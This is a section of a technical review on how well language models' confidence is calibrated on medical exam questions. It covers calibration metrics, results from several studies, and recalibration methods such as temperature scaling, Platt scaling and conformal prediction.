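Giving every answer a confidence of 0.72, the model's overall accuracy, makes the model perfectly calibrated but its confidence useless for finding errors, as lowering Model A's figures did earlier. It even improves the Brier score slightly. With the original figures, a doctor who checked the 40 less confident answers would find 16 of the 28 errors. If every answer had the same confidence, the doctor would have to pick 40 at random and would find about 11.

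The Brier score improves because it equals miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 in every row. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies (80% and 60%) are from the overall 72%, and is 0.0096. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and is 0.0145.

The original figures therefore lose more through miscalibration than they gain through resolution. The constant 0.72 has neither miscalibration nor resolution. Correcting the two groups' figures to 0.80 and 0.60 removes the miscalibration and keeps the resolution, which gives the best score of the three. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because the order of the answers has not changed. Methods such as temperature scaling make such corrections.

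Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly, they compared sampling agreement with stated confidence, which was given as phrases and converted into probabilities. Stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because its probabilities, once adjusted, stayed close to the models' overall accuracy.

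*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE. A study that reports only one of the two measures will miss one of these problems.

### When "calibrated" means something else

Like She and colleagues, Ren and colleagues describe confidence as calibrated based on AUROC. They first warn of "uncalibrated confidence scores" in medical consultations, then judge their 27 methods by AUROC, a related ranking measure called AUPRC, and two correlation coefficients. Halving every confidence score would leave all four unchanged, so none of them measures calibration. The results are still useful for choosing which cases to send to a doctor.

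A Brier score can cause a milder version of the same confusion. Bentegeac and colleagues describe token probability as better calibrated than stated confidence because its Brier scores were lower for every model. Both measures were scored on the same answers, so the uncertainty part of the Brier score is the same for each, but the difference could come from resolution as well as calibration. In the larger models, stated confidence sometimes had a lower binned calibration error, which measures calibration alone.

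Comparing Brier scores between models is even riskier. A model that is right 96% of the time and gives every answer 0.96 confidence has a Brier score of 0.038, far better than any in the table, but an AUROC of 0.5.

### Choices that change the result

With too few bins, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 36 of the 40 less confident answers in the example had been right instead of 24. The model would be underconfident on those answers and overconfident on the rest, with an ECE of 0.19. If all the answers were put in a single bin, the ECE would be only 0.01, because average confidence (83%) would almost match accuracy (84%).

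Using too many bins can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, because accuracy in small bins varies by chance. Suppose such a model gives 100 answers, all with confidence close to 70%. In ten bins of ten answers, each bin's accuracy will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, so the ECE will be about 0.11, as high as in the worked example. With one bin, it would be about 0.04. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins depends on the sample size. Ghosh and colleagues found that the calibration error of one confidence measure, read from the models' internal activations, rose from 0.034 to 0.050 when they used 15 bins instead of 10.

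Bins can have equal width (0.8 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1) or hold equal numbers of answers. Medical models often give nearly all their answers a confidence above 0.9, which leaves most equal-width bins almost empty. Equal-count bins generally give a less biased estimate of calibration error, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. The two methods can give very different results. After Byun and colleagues rescaled stated confidence on closed questions, the average calibration error was 0.038 with equal-width bins (the usual ECE) and 0.109 with equal-count bins. Calibration errors from two papers are comparable only if both papers binned answers the same way.

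**Option order.** Some models favour certain positions in the list. MedGemma changed its written answer 59.1% of the time when Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options, so confidence measured with one order is a poor guide to confidence with another. The bias was much weaker when they read the letter probabilities directly. Newer models are less sensitive to order. On 100 MedQA questions, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found no detectable effect of shuffling on the accuracy of three out of four recent models, while the fourth, GPT-5.5, scored 4 points higher with shuffled options. Warner and colleagues tested more models on more benchmarks and still found order effects in some of the strongest models. Testoni and Calixto shuffled the options for every sample, which makes a preference for a position show up as disagreement between samples.

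Stated confidence is the most sensitive to prompt wording, but other measures are affected too. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut MedGemma's accuracy from 47.6% to 35.7%, so a confidence figure that matched the first accuracy would be 11.9 percentage points too high for the second. In tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, changing the prompt made little difference to how well token probability ranked the answers. The largest reported gain from worked examples raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74. A calibration result therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and a clinic that rewrites the prompt needs to measure calibration again.

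Researchers use a bootstrap interval to estimate how much a result depends on the particular questions tested. They draw a new sample of the same size from those questions, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the 100-question example, that range would be roughly 0.05 to 0.20 for the ECE and 0.51 to 0.73 for the AUROC. The interval does not correct for small bins inflating the ECE, because every new sample also has small bins.

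Differences between methods should also be reported with intervals. Ghosh and colleagues predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated of their three measures and stated confidence the worst. When they pooled all their test data, the gap between the best and worst ECE was 0.007, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so they could not rank the measures. The pooled figure for each measure also came from a different set of questions. A clear difference between stated confidence and agreement appeared only on the 842 questions that had all three measures.

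When answers from several specialties are pooled, an AUROC above 0.5 can come entirely from differences between the specialties. Suppose that in the worked example, the 60 answers with 0.95 confidence were all about cardiology and the 40 with 0.65 were all about neurology. The AUROC over all 100 would still be 0.62. Within each specialty, however, every answer would have the same confidence, so the AUROC would be 0.5 and the confidence would not help a cardiologist find the model's errors.

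Testoni and Calixto broke their results down by 11 specialties and found that the ranking of models depended on the specialty and the measure. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (about 89% against 85%) but had a worse Brier score. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the small Llama-3.2-3B answered only about 51% of questions correctly but had the best AUROC of any model. Such breakdowns need far more questions than a pooled result. The six common specialties had 145 questions each, so a model with 85% accuracy made only about 22 errors per specialty.

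## How well calibrated are models on medical questions?

On exam questions, most tested models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and almost as much when they are wrong as when they are right. Both findings recur across studies with different models and questions. Results differ on whether the strongest models are overconfident, which measure of confidence works best, and whether more accurate models are better at flagging their own errors. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

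### Stated confidence

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two rewordings of each question. The models had to divide 100% among the four options. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions and asked for an answer with a single confidence figure. The table shows some results from both.

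| Model | Study | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Omar | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Omar | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 |
| GPT-4 | Omar | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 |
| GPT-4o | Omar | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Omar | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Tahermazandarani | 49.8% | 98.7% | +48.9 |
| GPT-4o | Tahermazandarani | 78.4% | 90.9% | +12.5 |
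| GPT-5 | Tahermazandarani | 82.8% | 80.9% | −1.9 |

The less accurate models are badly overconfident in both studies. In the tests by Omar and colleagues, they also tended to state higher confidence than the more accurate models, so a user cannot take high stated confidence as a sign that a model is accurate.

GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points in one study and overconfident by 12 in the other. The prompts may explain part of the difference. A model that has to divide 100% among four options will usually assign some probability to each, while a model that gives a single figure can give 90%. The questions also differed, so comparing the studies cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the questions. Either way, whether GPT-4o is overconfident depends on how it is tested as well as on the model.

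The second recurring finding is that stated confidence hardly changes when the model is wrong. Across the 12 models in the study by Omar and colleagues, mean confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Four models were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Llama-3-70B had the largest gap in the expected direction, at 5.9 points, followed by GPT-4o at 5.4 points. GPT-4o's confidence in individual answers varied by about 15 points around the averages for right and wrong answers, so its 5.4-point gap corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.60.

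### GPT-5 and other models of 2025

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had six commercial models answer 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They then showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated the ECE for each specialty and averaged the results.

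| Model | Accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter, because chance inflates an ECE measured on only 100 questions. With that few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.05, and averaging over 20 specialties does not remove this inflation. The true calibration error of the two best models may therefore be lower than measured.

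An ECE of 0.10 doesn't mean that at least one in ten answers is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues write that it does. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 70% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, but none of its errors has high confidence.

GPT-5 did well in both studies of MedMCQA. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5 made high-confidence errors on 3.4% of the questions, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4o and 49.8% for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B was wrong on 50.2% of the questions, so it made nearly all of its errors with high confidence.

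### When the right answer is missing

GPT-5 was well calibrated on ordinary exam questions but overconfident when none of the medical options was correct. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time, about half as often as GPT-4o (38.2%). GPT-5's average confidence fell from 80.9% to 69.1%, but was still 50 points higher than its accuracy.

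GPT-5 made high-confidence errors on 18.6% of questions in this test, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o, because its confidence fell further. The test is also a little unfair, because each question still contained all the information needed to answer it and only the answer was missing. A careful doctor might also object to "insufficient information".

In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the questions and options the same but added warnings that some clinical details might be missing. GPT-4o's average confidence fell by only 1.4 points under the strongest warning. No details were actually missing and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have hardly changed either. The researchers nevertheless regard the small drop as a failure to recognise uncertainty.

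### Token probability

Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on the same 2,522 MedQA questions. They ran their main tests in mid-2024, and newer models have since replaced all nine they used, so the figures are historical. For each model and measure, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives results for six of the models.

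| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Accuracy above / below threshold, stated | Accuracy above / below threshold, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 58% / 55% | 82% / 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 61% / 44% | 73% / 45% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 66% / 52% | 78% / 45% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 82% / 58% | 96% / 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 84% / 70% | 94% / 57% |
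| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 95% / 79% | 98% / 66% |

Token probability separated correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. A doctor who checked every GPT-4o answer below the token-probability threshold would have reviewed about 28% of the answers and caught 87% of the errors. With a threshold on stated confidence, the doctor would have reviewed about 38% and caught 74%. These figures slightly overstate performance, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same questions.

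Token probability was still overconfident. The best threshold was 91% or higher for every model, and for GPT-4o it rounded to 100%. A doctor reassured by a token probability of 90% would have been trusting an answer from the group that was right only 66% of the time. Small models were the worst calibrated. Phi-3-Mini's calibration error was more than 40 percentage points, compared with less than 10 for GPT-4o.

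*TCMQA* (2026) tested token-based confidence on a benchmark of 38,000 questions about traditional Chinese medicine. Accuracy rose with confidence in every model family tested. The paper also says that accuracy does not determine how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, since the average confidence gap between them was 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.1 for the similarly accurate Qwen3.5-9B. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the measure has no fixed scale and Qwen3.5's scores all fall in a narrower range, so a smaller gap could still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well.

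### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Testoni and Calixto compared several measures of uncertainty on ten open models and 1,810 questions. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers to each question, was the best overall for both calibration and discrimination. It worked well even for most of the small models, where stated confidence was less reliable than in the larger ones.

Token probability did badly in the same tests, which seems to contradict Bentegeac and colleagues. The results probably differ because Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter alone, while Testoni and Calixto combined the probabilities of all the words in a written answer, which also reflect uncertainty about phrasing.

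Repeated sampling also gives better calibration outside exam questions. *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* tested nine models on BLURB, a collection of 13 biomedical datasets that includes PubMedQA. The average calibration error was 27.3% when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated samples, 42.0% when models stated their confidence, and 44.2% for a hybrid of the two. The best model had an average error of 29.8%.

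Many BLURB tasks have answers that can be partly right, such as a list of two of the three treatments mentioned in an abstract. The study therefore used Flex-ECE, a version of ECE that gives such answers partial credit. This should matter little for PubMedQA, because a yes, no or maybe answer cannot be partly right. The averages are a poor guide to how well calibrated models are on PubMedQA because they cover six kinds of task, across which the error ranged from 23.9% to 46.6%.

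Agreement among a model's sampled answers is a misleading measure of confidence when the model repeats the same mistake. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on medical questions designed to defeat those that follow familiar patterns too rigidly. The strongest models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy, but their sampled answers agreed often enough to make them overconfident. The smaller models were even more overconfident.

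Sampling also takes a lot of computation, so Testoni and Calixto tested a less demanding signal on two models that write out their reasoning. They counted the words and word pieces in the reasoning, the self-directed questions, and the uses of "Wait". They then used 40% of the medical questions, with their correct answers, to fit a formula that turned the three counts into a confidence score. On the remaining questions, the score did nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed only one answer per question.

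The comparison favours the new method because its formula was trained on correct answers, whereas semantic entropy was not. More uses of "Wait" lowered the confidence score for DeepSeek-R1-70B but raised it for the other model, s1.1-32B, so a clinic could not apply one model's formula to another.

### Accuracy and model size

Bentegeac and colleagues found that more accurate models were better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Testoni and Calixto found no such pattern. In their main test, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC of the ten models, though its calibration was among the worst.

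The model that ranked first in the main test, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, fell behind two much larger models when Testoni and Calixto repeated the test at 1.0. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.4% | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
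| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| s1.1-32B | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 |

A model with 42% accuracy can rank its answers about as well as one with 78%. A likely reason is that the small model often guesses, so its answers scatter across the options and its confidence is low, while a strong model more often repeats the same wrong answer. Each AUROC also comes from a different set of errors, and the small model's errors were easier to distinguish from its correct answers. Low accuracy does not guarantee a high AUROC, though, since Mistral-7B was about as inaccurate as Llama-3.2-3B and ranked its answers far worse.

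Models trained on medical text were not consistently better calibrated than general-purpose models. One of them, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the repeated test, but another, OpenBioLLM-70B, had an ECE of 0.093, more than double that of the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B.

### Specialties and question types

In the study by Boie and colleagues, the models were most accurate and best calibrated on skin diseases, with an average ECE of 0.041. They were least accurate and worst calibrated on social and preventive medicine, where the ECE was 0.141 and the models were consistently overconfident.

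Lower accuracy alone could explain much of that difference, because an overconfident model that is equally confident in two specialties has a larger ECE in the one where it is less accurate. Boie and colleagues suggest that questions in preventive medicine may have more debatable answers, or that the training data may cover skin diseases better, but they did not test either explanation. An average over all specialties makes the models look better calibrated on preventive medicine than they are.

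Testoni and Calixto also found large differences between specialties, though some are based on very few errors. Semantic entropy applied to GPT-4.1, a commercial model, had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in neurology. The model made only about 15 errors in cardiology and 18 in neurology, so the gap could be partly chance.

GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the clinical psychology questions correctly but only 31% of those on speech and language pathology, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its AUROC on the speech and language pathology questions was 0.50. All ten open models also scored between 27% and 35% on them. Chance cannot explain such low scores across models of every size. The questions or their answer key may be at fault, and if the key is wrong, a calibration test would measure agreement with wrong answers.

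Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions into six types, using a language model whose labels matched a human's on 94 of 100 questions. Definition questions were the easiest, perhaps because they resemble glossary entries in the training data. Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types, where users would need it most. Only OpenBioLLM-70B got more than 70% of the procedure questions right, but it had the worst calibration and discrimination.

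Bentegeac and colleagues divided the MedQA questions more broadly, into basic science and clinical knowledge. Token probability ranked answers about equally well on both for every model.

### Sets of answers instead of one

A model can also express uncertainty by returning several options. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many to return so that the set contains the right answer at a target rate. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90%.

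They first asked a model each calibration question 20 times and recorded how often it chose the right option. They used those results to choose the minimum share of the 20 answers that an option needed to be included in the set. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the minimum was 25%. If 13 of its 20 answers to a new question were B, 6 were C and 1 was D, the set would contain B and C.

| Model | Accuracy of most frequent answer | Sets containing the right answer | Average options per set |
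|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.7% | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 89.7% | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.9% | 90.1% | 1.40 |

OpenBioLLM-70B reached the target by often adding a second option. Llama-3.1-70B missed it by 4.5 points, which is too large a gap to be chance on about 870 questions. The method is guaranteed to reach the target only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions, and the calibration questions were probably easier for Llama-3.1-70B than the new ones.

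The 90% target also applies to the average over all questions, not to each specialty. OpenBioLLM-70B met it overall, but its sets contained the right answer for only 86.2% of the questions on infectious diseases. A hospital department that needs the 90% rate for its own patients would have to check it on cases like theirs.

### The models of late 2026

None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and medical calibration results for them appear to be scarce. Results for slightly older 2026 models vary widely. In the small MedQA test by She and colleagues, for example, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers well for Qwen3.7-Plus but hardly better than chance for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek result rests on very few incorrect answers.

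A few studies of medical images include fairly recent models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* asked each model about every case 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ECE was 0.216 with stated confidence and 0.119 with a measure based on answer consistency. The difference was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.284 against 0.266), and the simplest consistency measure, the share of answers that agreed with the majority, was slightly worse than stated confidence.

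*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, reports an ECE of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini 3 Pro, but almost equal Brier scores (0.104 and 0.109). Claude was probably underconfident. A model that is right in 95% of cases but always gives 70% confidence would have an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.11, close to Claude's figures. Some recent models may therefore be underconfident, unlike the models of 2024, which were overconfident.

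General tests also point that way for one Claude model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions on non-medical subjects such as mathematics and spatial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best Brier score, 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, scored 0.367. Guessing at random with 25% confidence each time would have scored 0.1875.

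For the newest models, the nearest available evidence concerns general knowledge, not medicine. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

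These rates measure a model's willingness to decline a question, which is different from calibration. A model that guesses with 30% confidence may be well calibrated, but the firm's measure would still penalize every wrong guess. To assess calibration, a medical test would also have to record the model's confidence in each answer.

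## Can poor calibration be corrected after training?

Overconfidence is often easy to correct without retraining the model. In a process called recalibration, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and fit a formula that adjusts its confidence on new questions. Afterwards, the model's confidence can match its accuracy closely on average but be no more useful than before for identifying wrong answers.

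In November 2026, Mariya applied the standard methods to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Arabic-centred Jais, using 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions from MedAraBench. This single-author study tested two small models in compressed form, so its exact figures may not hold for larger ones. The English and Arabic questions also differ in subject and level, so gaps between the two sets of results may not be due to language.

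### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the raw score of every answer option by the same positive number *T* before converting the scores into probabilities. If *z* is an option's score and *p* its original probability, its new probability is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the two forms are equivalent, so a tester who has only the probabilities can still use the method. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.90, A 0.06, B 0.03 and D 0.01. With *T* = 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so C falls to 0.65 and A rises to 0.17. Values of *T* above 1 lower confidence, and values below 1 raise it.

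The temperature setting that controls randomness in sampling uses the same formula, but a user picks its value by hand. For calibration, researchers choose the *T* that minimises the average of −ln *q* for the right option over labelled questions not used in training. This penalises confident errors heavily. The penalty is 4.6 when the right option has a probability of 0.01, and 1.4 when it has a probability of 0.25.

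The method became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that this single number corrected most of the overconfidence in image classifiers. It cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a test with 100 kinds of object. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the ECE fell only from 8.0% to 4.1%.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so C is still the most probable option and the model's accuracy doesn't change. More flexible methods can change the order. Matrix scaling, for example, recomputes each score as a weighted sum of all the scores plus a constant, which can put a different option first. With 100 categories, it has 10,100 numbers to fit. In the image test, it overfitted the labelled examples and raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

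Even temperature scaling can go wrong when there are too few labelled questions. If the model gets all of them right, the best-fitting *T* shrinks towards zero, which pushes the model's confidence in every answer towards 100%. A model with 96% accuracy has about a 13% chance of making no errors on 50 questions. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this problem by forbidding values of *T* below 1.

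### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to a record of which answers were right:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

Here *z* can be the log-odds of the model's confidence, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In the earlier example of 100 answers, the model was right on 80% of those with 0.95 confidence and 60% of those with 0.65 confidence. The best fit is *a* = 0.42 and *b* = 0.14, which turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.65 into 0.60. A new answer with 0.85 confidence would get a corrected confidence of 0.71.

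Platt scaling needs only one confidence score per answer, so it also works on stated confidence and sampling agreement. It can therefore be used with commercial models that do not provide token probabilities.

The constant *b* in Platt scaling matters for classifiers with two labels. Temperature scaling leaves a 50% risk at 50% and moves all other risks either towards 50% or away from it, so it cannot lower every risk at once. The MedJev model greatly overestimated hospital patients' risk of death, so correcting it required lowering roughly all its predicted risks. Platt scaling can do this by making *b* negative, but some predictions may then fall below 50%, which changes their label.

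### Why neither method finds the wrong answers

Both formulas use only the model's scores, so a right answer and a wrong answer with identical scores still get identical confidence after the correction. The labelled questions show how often the model is wrong at a given confidence level, but not which of the new answers at that level are wrong.

Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence when *a* is positive, so the AUROC does not change. If the original confidence does not help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, the best fit has *a* close to 0, and every answer gets a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy, like the constant 0.72 in the earlier example.

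When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how some of them rank by confidence. The new confidence depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options, as well as on the top option's probability. This can raise or lower the AUROC slightly, but the fitting procedure does not optimize it.

### One temperature on two medical benchmarks

Mariya fitted *T* on a random half of each set of questions, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times.

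| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Average *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.386 | 0.068 | 8.7 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.486 | 0.035 | 10.9 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.242 | 0.042 | 3.4 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.309 | 0.042 | 5.7 |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using a single number, removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. Qwen needed a very high temperature because it gave most of its answers confidence close to 100%. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally, *T* = 8.7 lowers 99% confidence to about 39%, but 99.9999% only to about 65%. Both answers would have looked nearly certain to a user before scaling made the difference between them visible. Qwen's corrected confidence on the English questions ranged from about 29% to 83%.

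Scaling revealed little variation in Jais's confidence. After scaling, 98% of its Arabic answers had confidence near either 0.27 or 0.33, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing.

Scaling by a single number also cannot correct errors that differ between confidence levels. On the English questions, it made Jais underconfident where the model was most accurate. Jais's most confident group of answers had an average confidence of 53% after scaling, but 79% of them were correct. Although the group had only 61 answers, that gap is too large to be chance.

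Temperature scaling also did not correct Jais's bias toward choosing option C. The model chose C for 49% of the English questions, though C was right for only 22%. A method that adjusts each letter's score separately could reduce this bias, but Mariya did not test one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a single answer. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has three steps. Suppose the target is 90% and there are 99 labelled questions.

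1. For each labelled question, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. If the right option had 0.70, the score is 0.30. High scores mean bad misses.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. With *n* questions and a permitted error rate α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, return every option whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, that means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

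If the options for a new question have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains two options. If a single option has a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that option. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, the set contains all four options and gives the user no information.

The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right option}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

When the new question's score is ranked with the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right option. This argument does not require the model to be good. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores were random noise, the sets would hold a random selection of options, large enough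 to meet the target.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means the new question must be like the labelled ones, so that if they were all shuffled together, nothing would mark it out as the new one. If a clinic sets the threshold on exam questions and then applies it to discharge letters, this assumption is broken and the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee is also only an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups, with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the overall rate is exactly 90%. A hospital can set a separate threshold for each group if it has enough labelled cases from each. No method can guarantee the rate for every individual patient without further assumptions.

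Finally, the target rate holds only on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so the threshold from any one set may do somewhat better or worse. With 1,000 labelled questions and a 90% target, the true rate is usually between 88% and 92%. With 100 questions, it is usually between roughly 84% and 95%.

### What the sets looked like

Mariya tested split conformal prediction in 24 settings: two models, two languages, three coverage targets (80%, 90% and 95%), and probabilities with and without temperature scaling. In all 24, the share of answer sets containing the right option was within 0.6 percentage points of the target. This was expected, because the labelled and test questions were random parts of the same benchmark. They were therefore exchangeable, which is the condition the method's coverage guarantee requires.

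The size of the sets is more informative. The table shows the results for the 90% target after temperature scaling.

| Model and questions | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

Randomly chosen sets would need to include 90% of the options to reach the same target, so Jais's sets on the Arabic questions were almost no better than random. Two thirds of them included every option. Temperature scaling did not help much; Qwen's English sets averaged 2.51 options with or without it.

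Users would be most inclined to trust the sets with a single option, but these fell short of the target. Qwen's single-option sets were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. The overall rate still came to 90% because a set containing every option always includes the correct answer.

Results also varied by subject. For Qwen, the share of sets containing the right option ranged from 81% to 96% across English subjects and from 78% to 96% across Arabic ones. The 78% was for Arabic surgery, and with 128 questions it is too far below 90% to be due to chance. The 81% was for English microbiology, which had only 74 questions, so that shortfall might be due to chance.

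Free-text answers are harder to handle because, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains, the right answer can take many equivalent forms, so there is no fixed list of options to score. A method that builds its sets from the model's sampled answers cannot reach a 90% target if the right answer appears among the samples for only 80% of the questions. Some researchers count an answer as right if its meaning is close enough, but the guarantee then covers answers that may be incomplete or misleading.

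### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use two quantities to describe a system that abstains below a confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, a different meaning from the one in conformal prediction. Risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{all answers given}}$$

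Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. As the system answers fewer questions, the curve drops steeply if confidence ranks the answers well and stays flat if confidence is useless. The curve depends only on this ranking, so a badly calibrated model can have an excellent curve.

Mariya ranked the questions by the gap between the scores of the top two options. Temperature scaling divides every score, and therefore every gap, by the same number *T*, so it does not change the ranking or these results.

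| Model and questions | Error rate, all answered | 60% answered | 20% answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.439 | 0.308 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.570 | 0.493 | 0.354 |
| Jais, English | 0.631 | 0.590 | 0.448 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.692 | 0.658 | 0.543 |

Abstention helped most where the model was already most accurate. When Qwen gave only the fifth of its English answers it was most confident in, it got about 55 of 563 wrong, and a person would have had to handle the other 2,253 questions. Jais was wrong on almost half of the English questions it was most confident about, so no threshold in the table would make it usable.

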